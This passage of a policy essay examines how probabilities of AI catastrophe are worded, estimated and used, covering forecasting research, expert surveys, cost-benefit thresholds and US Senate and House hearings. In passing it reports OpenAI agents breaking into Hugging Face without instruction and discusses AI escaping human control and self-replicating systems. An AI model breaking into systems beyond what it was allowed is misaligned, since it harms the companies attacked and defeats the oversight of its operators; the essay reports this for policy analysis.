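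Printing the numbers next to the words helped, and for the most extreme phrases it doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the IPCC's. Even so, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that only about 40% of people gave matching answers when they could see the figures. Budescu told them that some readers might have let their opinion of the event influence their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions. The same could easily happen with AI. A legislator who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction may take "unlikely" to mean one in a thousand, while a worried one may take it to mean one in three.

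These results complicate the example of the minister, because words do not always make a risk look smaller. If lay readers interpret every phrase as closer to 50% than the writer meant, some will take "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Kent was concerned with the attitude a phrase conveys, which is separate from the probability readers assign to it. A minister asked what "very unlikely" meant might guess 15% and still treat the phrase as permission to do nothing.

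Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived scales from evidence about what people already take the phrases to mean. Readers understood these scales better than those used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. Budescu (2016) also advised the IPCC to let its authors put a narrower range after a phrase where the data justified it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". The two advisers in the example could then write "very unlikely (5–8%)" and "very unlikely (15–20%)", and the minister would see that they disagreed.

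These findings apply to AI fairly directly, because researchers can test what readers understand without waiting to see whether the forecast event happens. However, the participants in the IPCC study were lay people, and ministers or congressional staff who read forecasts every week might do better.

### Decisions based on numbers

If numbers make guesses look like measurements, they might encourage officials to take bigger risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 students at two American military colleges, mostly officers at about the rank of colonel, and on about 3,000 members of the public recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to aid local forces against insurgents, with the chances given either in words or in percentages. They then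 rated their support for the plan, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

The numbers made people more cautious, if they had any effect. Among the public, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower when the chances were given as percentages. In the main group of 208 officials, the average difference was only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance. A second group of 199 officials read just one version of the hostage scenario, and their support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Percentages also made them almost a point more in favor of waiting for more information. The main group reacted similarly to that version, so the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes largely from one scenario.

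A mismatch between the words and the numbers may explain part of the effect. In that version, one group read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, and the other read that the chance was 35%. But an earlier review of how people interpret such phrases, which the researchers used elsewhere in their study, found that "unlikely" suggests a chance of about 16%. The people who saw the number may therefore have thought the raid more dangerous. They also saw slightly lower chances of success than the words usually suggest. The researchers left open why numbers reduced support.

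The experiment is still good evidence against the fear that percentages make officials reckless, but it is harder to apply to AI. In the hostage story, the cautious choice was to hold back. With AI, a more cautious minister might delay a law until she has better evidence, or might delay the release of a new model. The chances in that version of the story were also all at least 35%, so the experiment cannot show how officials respond to a 10% chance of disaster.

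### Overconfidence

In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had participants make the estimates themselves. They asked 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and told some participants to answer in percentages and others in words. They scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes are penalized most. Giving 90% to a true statement scores 0.01, while giving 90% to a false one scores 0.81.

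Officials who answered in percentages did 14% worse on average than officials who answered in words, mainly because they chose more extreme probabilities. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the officials using words. The researchers had to convert the words into numbers to score them, and other conversions shrank the gap to as little as 6%. The gap was not significant among the better-performing half of the officials. The problem therefore seems to affect mostly people who are poor at estimating, and the researchers thought training could correct it.

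Friedman's later study suggests that avoiding numbers would not prevent overconfidence. It covered 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates between 2015 and 2023. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Their overconfidence was similar whether they answered in numbers or words. Two minutes of training significantly reduced it, so training is an obvious first step for any office that wants to state probabilities.

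The officials were also especially prone to false positives, judging statements to be true too readily. Friedman suggests that analysts always consider several hypotheses. An official who asks only "How likely is it that AI causes a catastrophe?" may therefore get a higher answer than one who first asks people to list the other ways the future could go.

These were quick survey answers, and considered judgements may be better. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

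### The accuracy lost by rounding

If people cannot tell a 10% chance from a 15% chance, a phrase that covers both loses no information. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a US-government-funded forecasting tournament team. The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers moved each forecast to the middle of the range covered by the matching phrase and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

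Sorting forecasts into the ICD 203 bands made the scores of all forecasters together 0.7% worse on average. This small loss supports officials who say the phrases are good enough for ordinary purposes. But the scores of the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year, became 6.1% worse. Sorting forecasts into low, medium and high made the overall scores 11.8% worse, and sorting them into just two groups, as phrases like "we believe" effectively do, made them 31.4% worse. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Skill, practice and an hour's training predicted this ability far better than education or mathematical fluency did, so the analysts Kent called poets could probably learn it.

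For catastrophes, however, the Brier score understates how much rounding can matter. Suppose an event has a 6% chance of happening, and a reader told that it is "very unlikely" assumes 12.5%, the middle of the ICD 203 band. On average, the reader's score will be only about 7% worse than if they had used 6%. But they will expect more than twice as much harm, and might spend twice as much on preventing it. An adviser with good reason to say 6% should therefore give that figure.

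This research cannot settle whether anyone has such good reason in the case of AI. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none looked several years ahead. Precision helped with both the longer and the shorter forecasts within that range, but a forecast for the end of the century lies far outside it. Judges could also check the outcome of every question in the tournament, so forecasters could learn from their results. There is no comparable set of resolved questions about AI catastrophes on which to score or train forecasters. A researcher who has proved accurate about elections may deserve more trust than one who has not, but her record does not show that she can tell a 6% chance of human extinction from a 19% chance.

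Kent would have let her decline to give a number. For an important event whose odds no one could estimate, he recommended writing "possible", without a number or adjective, in the hope that readers would make contingency plans. He also knew that the people who commission estimates seldom accept this. When analysts said that something was impossible to estimate, these people would often ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to get a figure from someone who knew less.

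## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think that governments should stop asking for the probability of human extinction from AI. They object to laws based on these forecasts, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

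### The case against using the number

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, to a theory or to her own judgement. Insurers use past cases when they estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans and whether humans would lose control of it.

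A theory can help people estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the larger ones are. Physics and some data from nuclear tests give a rough idea of how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. There is no comparable model for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but those estimates provide no information about loss of control.

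This leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and at least a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone could offer.

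A forecaster's track record would not settle whom to believe, even if it included many rare events. If one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will report 1% for a one-in-a-million event. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, and each disagreement worsens the second forecaster's expected Brier score on that question by at most 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the two would need to answer about a trillion questions before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring better, assuming they answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and tens of thousands would be enough, but people in the Good Judgment Project made fewer than 500 forecasts each on average. A forecaster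 could therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold for a whole career without anyone noticing.

The two critics suspected that most errors overstated the risk. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. The critics deliberately left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Their list of biases therefore can't show that the true risk is lower than the survey estimates.

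Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned legitimacy, which is separate from accuracy. They argued that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who stops a company from releasing a model has to explain why, and if the reason is a probability, the forecaster has to supply the explanation.

A probability can be accurate even if the people it affects cannot examine the reasoning behind it. Suppose a forecaster had judged the odds of rare disasters correctly for a century but could never explain how. A company that lost its business because of one of her estimates would have no reasoning to dispute. If another forecaster published every assumption, the company could dispute them, but the forecast could still be badly wrong.

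### Replies

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make claims about the future, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" of the risk, and she asked what range they meant.

She thinks numbers let people see what would change one another's minds. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would then raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second, who gives it an 80% chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

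The example contains a mistake. Someone who sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand must already put the risk at one in 100,000 or more, which is at least ten times the figure Hickman gave her. But the mistake helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if she had called the risk "negligible".

Hickman also pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. While commentators contradicted one another, Metaculus's combined estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February. For AI, she proposed tracking who is repeatedly wrong about shorter-term developments. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones, so their disagreement with Hickman is about how far skill at those forecasts carries over to predicting extinction. Someone who has correctly predicted what new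 models can do deserves more trust about when very capable AI will arrive, but that record is much weaker evidence that they can predict whether people could control it.

Forecasts can address catastrophe more directly if they are conditional on something people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median answer was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities. It would take decades to check either number, but evaluators can test whether a model has those capabilities. A government could announce in advance that it will require safeguards once a model has them.

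Other critics said that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is small. These critics thought Narayanan and Kapoor therefore had no basis for being confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the critics asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk is high.

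This reply does address legitimacy, because the people who would die in a catastrophe have not agreed to the risk either, and a government that lets a company endanger them also owes them reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Governments often put it on the operator of a dangerous activity instead, as when a nuclear plant's operator has to show that the plant is safe before it can open. Who should bear the burden for very powerful AI depends on whether building it is more like publishing software or opening a nuclear plant. Even if the burden falls on the company, a regulator still has to decide how much safety is enough.

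A third reply is that policymakers who refuse to give a probability still rely on one when they decide. If a safeguard would be worth its cost at any risk above 1%, a minister who rejects it on cost grounds is acting as though the risk is no higher than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to giving a number themselves. When an official described her 15% estimate as optimistic, they wrote that it was about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of roughly 0.015%.

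The argument that a policy already implies an unstated probability answers the complaint about accuracy well, since people can criticise and correct an estimate more easily once it is stated. It doesn't address legitimacy, because telling a company that the ban implies a risk above 1% doesn't show whether its model is dangerous. Hickman's argument has the same weakness where it concerns extinction itself. It is stronger where a rule depends on a capability that evaluators can demonstrate, because the government can then cite public evidence, although it still has to explain why that capability is dangerous.

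### What the surveys found

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 round and that the median answer was 5%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median rose to 10% in the next round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

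Only 10% of those invited to the later survey replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Narayanan and Kapoor had repeated this criticism of the survey series. Katja Grace, who leads the series, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated its methods because of misunderstandings. The survey may also have missed many of the people closest to the newest systems, because AI Impacts invites researchers who publish at certain conferences, and those at the leading companies now publish there less.

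*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. Their answers are weak support for the human figure, because the models learned from human writing, which probably included articles about these surveys.

Two newer panels answered questions about different events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts were asked for separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress before 2030.

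| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or damage of similar gravity, such as the collapse of democracy | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
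| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is slow | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% (median) |

The highest probability in the table is for the least severe event. In the Delphi study, a cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues warned that their numbers summarise expert beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could push some risks above or below 10%. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", without saying in that sentence that a financial loss alone would count as catastrophic.

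The same people can give different probabilities depending on how catastrophe is defined. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, over five times their figure for extinction. Disempowerment is harder to define, since it could leave everyone alive but no longer in charge. A 2023 follow-up used a broader definition of existential catastrophe, which included the human population falling below one million and staying there for a million years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation, which some people could survive, and warns that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without its time span and assumptions.

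Individual estimates often lack a time frame or stated conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an interview in which Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK institute, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI had put the risk at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A minister can infer almost nothing from the gap between 50% and 70% about how much the two men disagree.

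Dates also change as estimates get passed on. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", but the article quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as saying within the next decade. The summary thus shortens the period from ten years to about four. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

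The form of the question may matter even more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a blog post by titotal, quotes a Forecasting Research Institute study of 912 American college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The researchers later gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer as a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the later answers, or the percentage format may have raised the earlier ones, since people rarely use percentages below 1%. It is hard to believe that most of these members of the public had a fixed number in mind, though experts might be steadier.

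### When the number matters

Whether an official needs to settle these disagreements depends on what she has to decide. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy $100 trillion of value, a little less than a year of world output. A proposed safety measure costs $100 billion, which is 0.1% of that, and cuts the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth, so that a 10% risk would become 9%. If p is the probability without the measure, the expected saving is p × 0.1 × $100 trillion. The measure pays for itself only if

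p > 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

The measure costs $100 billion, and its expected saving is $300 billion if the official uses the 3% probability that AI experts gave in 2022. The expected saving falls to $38 billion with the superforecasters' 0.38%, so whether the measure is worth buying depends on which group the official believes.

She might not have to if the measure cost a different amount. At $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and both groups' medians would justify the measure. At $3 trillion, the threshold would rise to 30%, and neither median would justify it.

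Narayanan and Kapoor feared that even a 1% risk of losing billions of lives would push governments towards drastic steps such as stopping AI development. More than half the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. If policies are judged by expected losses, a 1% risk does not necessarily justify such steps, because the decision also depends on the losses they would cause and how much they would reduce the risk. For example, if stopping caused losses equal to 2% of those from a catastrophe and halved the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the initial risk was above 4%.

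How much a measure reduces the risk matters as much as the risk itself, but gets far less attention. If the $100 billion measure cut the probability by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the threshold would be 10%. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, it would never be worth its cost, and a higher p would strengthen the case against it. Two officials who agree on p could therefore disagree about a bill. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to imagine that governments and companies had adopted pragmatic safety measures, the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. But this result was for a whole package of measures, and a legislator usually has to vote on a single one.

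The probability and the measure also have to cover the same years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If the deaths in such a catastrophe were valued at the same $100 trillion, a measure that expired in 2030 would fall far short of the threshold in the slow case and only just reach it in the rapid one. An official considering such a measure might learn more by asking how fast AI is improving than by collecting more estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

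Uncertainty about p is not a reason to treat it as zero. An official who thinks 0.01% and 4% are equally plausible should use the average, about 2%, which is above the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask why she considers the two figures equally plausible, and she may be no better able to justify that judgment than the forecasters were to justify theirs.

The calculation also ignores who bears the losses from a precaution. A small developer of open models might lose its whole business to protect everyone else, and the government cannot determine from p whether that is fair. The calculation requires a value for human lives, too. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction can calculate a loss so large that almost any precaution appears worthwhile, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny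 chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

Some measures have benefits that don't depend on the probability of catastrophe. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents could help the police and the victims even if the risk of extinction were zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of policy. When a measure's value does depend on the probability, an official should also ask what the forecaster assumed governments would do. If an estimate of 3% assumes that governments will pass strict safety laws, the risk without those laws is higher, and an official who uses the 3% figure to decide whether to pass them will undervalue them.

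## Risk estimates in hearings and public politics

When Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee questioned AI experts in May 2023, each senator had seven minutes for three witnesses. In that time a witness can easily leave a question half answered, and the reply goes into an official transcript that anyone can quote for years. People in AI safety still argue over two early exchanges about AI catastrophe in which the senators got no estimate, partly because of how they asked.

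### Jason Matheny's answer

On 8 March 2023 Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, ended a hearing by asking three witnesses about artificial general intelligence. He mentioned the "apocalyptic, scary stories" people told about it, then asked what risks it posed and "how likely is that actually in the near future?" The transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), leaves it unclear whether "that" referred to the technology itself or to an apocalypse.

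Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, left estimates of likelihood to her more technical colleagues. "I never want to make a prediction on a congressional panel," she said. She thought advanced systems would intensify problems that AI was already causing, so Congress should deal with those first. Peters replied that AI was moving too fast for Congress to wait for harm before regulating, which was why he asked about "the probability of even more powerful systems". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that AGI did not keep him up at night. He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine learning system, and he was willing to bet that more powerful systems would do the same kinds of harm.

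The last witness was Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question," he said. The measures he thought worthwhile whether AGI was near or far included standards backed by outside audits, checks on where large amounts of computing power go, and a better understanding of AI among policymakers.

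Some people in AI safety later accused Matheny of dodging the question. Senator Peters had raised apocalyptic risk, and the other two witnesses had avoided the subject. Matheny didn't challenge their answers, so a listener would probably assume he agreed with them. His critics thought that anyone who believed AI might kill everyone should have said so when a senator asked. One critic conceded that Matheny had said nothing false and distinguished hiding a belief from lying about it.

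The transcript also supports a kinder reading. Peters had just restated his question as one about the probability of more powerful systems, and few people could honestly have claimed to know that in March 2023. Someone who cannot predict when a technology will arrive has good reason to recommend measures that help whether it comes soon or late. RAND specialises in this kind of advice. In ChinaTalk's interview *RAND's Matheny on AI X-Risk and Bureaucracy*, Matheny singled out RAND's research on decisions under deep uncertainty as especially important. Researchers in that field look for policies that would work tolerably well across many possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely each future is.

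Earlier in the hearing, Matheny had said in his opening statement that AI posed "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared", including new cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons. He had also told Peters that he worried about China using AI to design pathogens that would target particular ethnic groups. Six weeks after the hearing, he testified to another Senate committee. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a video about that testimony, Matheny (2023) said that what kept him up at night was the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defences. He thought the strongest argument for a pause in AI development was that American companies needed time to stop others from stealing their models.

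However, all of these dangers involve people misusing AI. Peters had also asked what risks AGI itself posed. Matheny answered the part of the question about timing but never said whether such a system might escape human control. The transcript doesn't show what he believed, so it is unclear whether he was evading the question, though a follow-up from Peters would probably have cleared this up. Matheny may have had no settled view to hide, but if he thought extinction was a serious possibility, he could have said so without giving a date or a percentage.

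### Sam Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal asked a more direct question two months later, on 16 May 2023, with the witnesses under oath. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows that he read out an old statement in which Sam Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, said that job losses were his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

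Altman talked about jobs and did not name a nightmare. He said GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was a tool and "not a creature". He expected it to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and said he was very optimistic about the work people would do in future. Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, then described her company's training courses.

The third witness, Gary Marcus, was a retired New York University professor and a frequent critic of the AI industry. After giving his own view on jobs, he said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, though he wondered aloud whether he was allowed to say so. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," Marcus added.

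When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. Blumenthal thanked him for setting an example to other companies, and the next senator asked about elections.

Calling this a lie of omission, as some critics did, seems too strong, because Blumenthal himself had read Altman's most alarming statement into the record. But the senators did not learn whether Altman still believed it, or how strongly. Altman's phrase "significant harm" could describe a rigged election or the death of everyone on Earth. He also passed up two chances to tell Blumenthal that the statement was not about jobs. Marcus did so instead, treating the hearing rather like an academic seminar, where people expect colleagues to point out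 unanswered questions.

Two weeks later Altman and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence public statement that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no numerical estimate of the risk. Altman was evidently willing to use the word "extinction" in a statement that many others had also signed, but a senator's question would have required him to say what he personally believed.

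Although nobody had given the senators a probability, Altman's vague answer still had some effect on the hearing. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, repeated the phrase about things going "quite wrong" and asked which part of the government could respond. Marcus proposed a cabinet-level organisation. Altman supported an international body and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, as a precedent.

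Leach (2026) studied this subcommittee's AI hearings from 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. An executive might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make a product sound powerful, and a senator with seven minutes for questions can't easily tell which is happening.

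### A number changes on its way to the public

The same subcommittee returned to the subject on 25 July 2023, in the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Oversight of A.I* (2023). The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two leading academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, an online post, began as notes of a handful of quotes about existential risk, but the hearing covered the subject to a surprising extent.

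Bengio, Amodei and Russell mostly described dangers that senators could act on. Bengio said that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now thought it might arrive within a few years or decades. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Russell asked how humans could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves, and he wanted rules against systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers. Legislators can act more easily on a timeline or a specific behaviour to ban than on a probability of extinction. A rule like Russell's against breaking into other computers would have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face three years later.

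Amodei did not give the senators an overall probability of catastrophe, but on a podcast that autumn he said the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" might be between 10% and 25%.

Control AI, a campaign group launched by people at the AI company Conjecture, soon put Amodei's picture on its X banner beside the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." The group was campaigning against responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. Anthropic had such a policy, so the group was using Amodei's estimate against his own company's approach to safety.

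The banner dropped the word "might" and the lower end of Amodei's range. Its "one in four" was more than 40% higher than the middle of that range, 17.5%. The banner also replaced a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which could leave billions of people alive, with extinction. This last change could matter most. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters thought AI was over five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone. If Amodei saw a similar gap between a catastrophe and extinction, his probability of extinction would have been roughly 2% to 5%. Nobody could work that out from what he had said, and the banner did not indicate that he had described a different event.

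One critic of the banner accepted that advocates find uncertainty hard to convey, but suggested "one in six" and "global catastrophe" instead, which would have fitted on the banner just as well. But someone who worked on the campaign and had watched for dishonesty said that its organisers constantly asked whether what they were saying was true and whether they believed it.

The banner started an argument about whether quoting people's risk estimates against them discourages candour. Campaigners can quote only the chief executives who speak openly about extinction, and if they attack those executives, other leaders may learn to keep quiet. Leaders may also decide against adopting a safety policy if they see another leader attacked for adopting one.

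Others replied that leaders who may be putting everyone at risk owe the public their real beliefs, whatever the consequences. They regretted that the frankest people would get the most criticism, but did not think critics should hold back to make honesty more comfortable. Someone on the first side answered that hoping for honesty is not a strategy, and that campaigners should create incentives for companies to behave well. But campaigners can also create an incentive for honesty by criticising leaders who stay vague.

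*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, an online dialogue prompted by the same campaign, also argues that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else. Suppose ten company leaders privately put the risk at about 15%. If only one says so publicly, that leader looks like a crank or a hypocrite and faces all the criticism alone. Reporters would have much less reason to single anyone out if all ten said so.

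Both sides can be right, provided that campaigners quote accurately. Amodei was building a technology he thought had a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, and it was fair to ask him why, as any leader in that position should expect. Misquotation is worse because careful wording offers no protection against it. Amodei had given a hedged range for a fairly broad event, much as the advice on reasoning transparency recommends, and the banner showed only the top number. A leader who saw this might conclude that there was no point in being precise.

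Amodei continued to discuss risk publicly. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). By then he was giving the same number as the banner, though still not for extinction. But one chief executive with a large audience is poor evidence of how others responded. A junior researcher has more to lose from a hostile headline, and nobody can count the people who read the banner and decided to say nothing.

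### The Senate forum and the House hearing

On 6 December 2023 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a closed-door forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The participants' written statements are public, but there is no official transcript of the senators' questions or the answers.

Some disputed the emphasis on doomsday. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opened her statement with a section headed "Fears about God-like AI". Janet Haven, who ran Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, conceded that a doomsday scenario was a risk but argued that it should not distract Congress from harms Americans were already suffering. She wrote that politicians who acted to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people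 and cities, but that there was no equivalent evidence that AI's existential threat deserved lawmakers' "undivided attention".

Haven's argument is about which kind of evidence should come first when Congress has limited time, so it doesn't depend on whether the probability is 1% or 10%. The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because the break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can attack a real company without anyone telling them to. This is very far from evidence that AI could kill everyone, but legislators can investigate the break-in, and it falls between the harms Haven wanted Congress to address and the ones she considered hypothetical.

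People who reject the extinction scenario sometimes support the same measures as people who fear it. Robert Atkinson, who founded Omaar's think tank, told a separate gathering of lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us." According to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, he added that the federal government should seriously fund AI safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". A committee could vote on a research budget without deciding whether he was right about extinction.

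By June 2025 some politicians were raising the subject themselves. They did so at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, whose transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). One witness, Mark Beall, was a former Pentagon official who worked for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. In his written statement, he described a race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as "humanity against time and our own creation" rather than a typical race between two nations (Beall, 2025). He warned of an "existential crisis" if any nation, particularly a hostile one, built such a system under current conditions.

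Beall's warning suited his audience. A committee set up over concerns about China could easily accept that a Chinese superintelligence would be dangerous, and he said an American one would pose the same danger. He gave examples that members could picture, such as ruined electricity grids, incurable viruses and emptied bank accounts. He also cited Nobel laureates and claimed that the people building these systems were buying remote bunkers, but that gossip doesn't help Congress judge how large the risk is.

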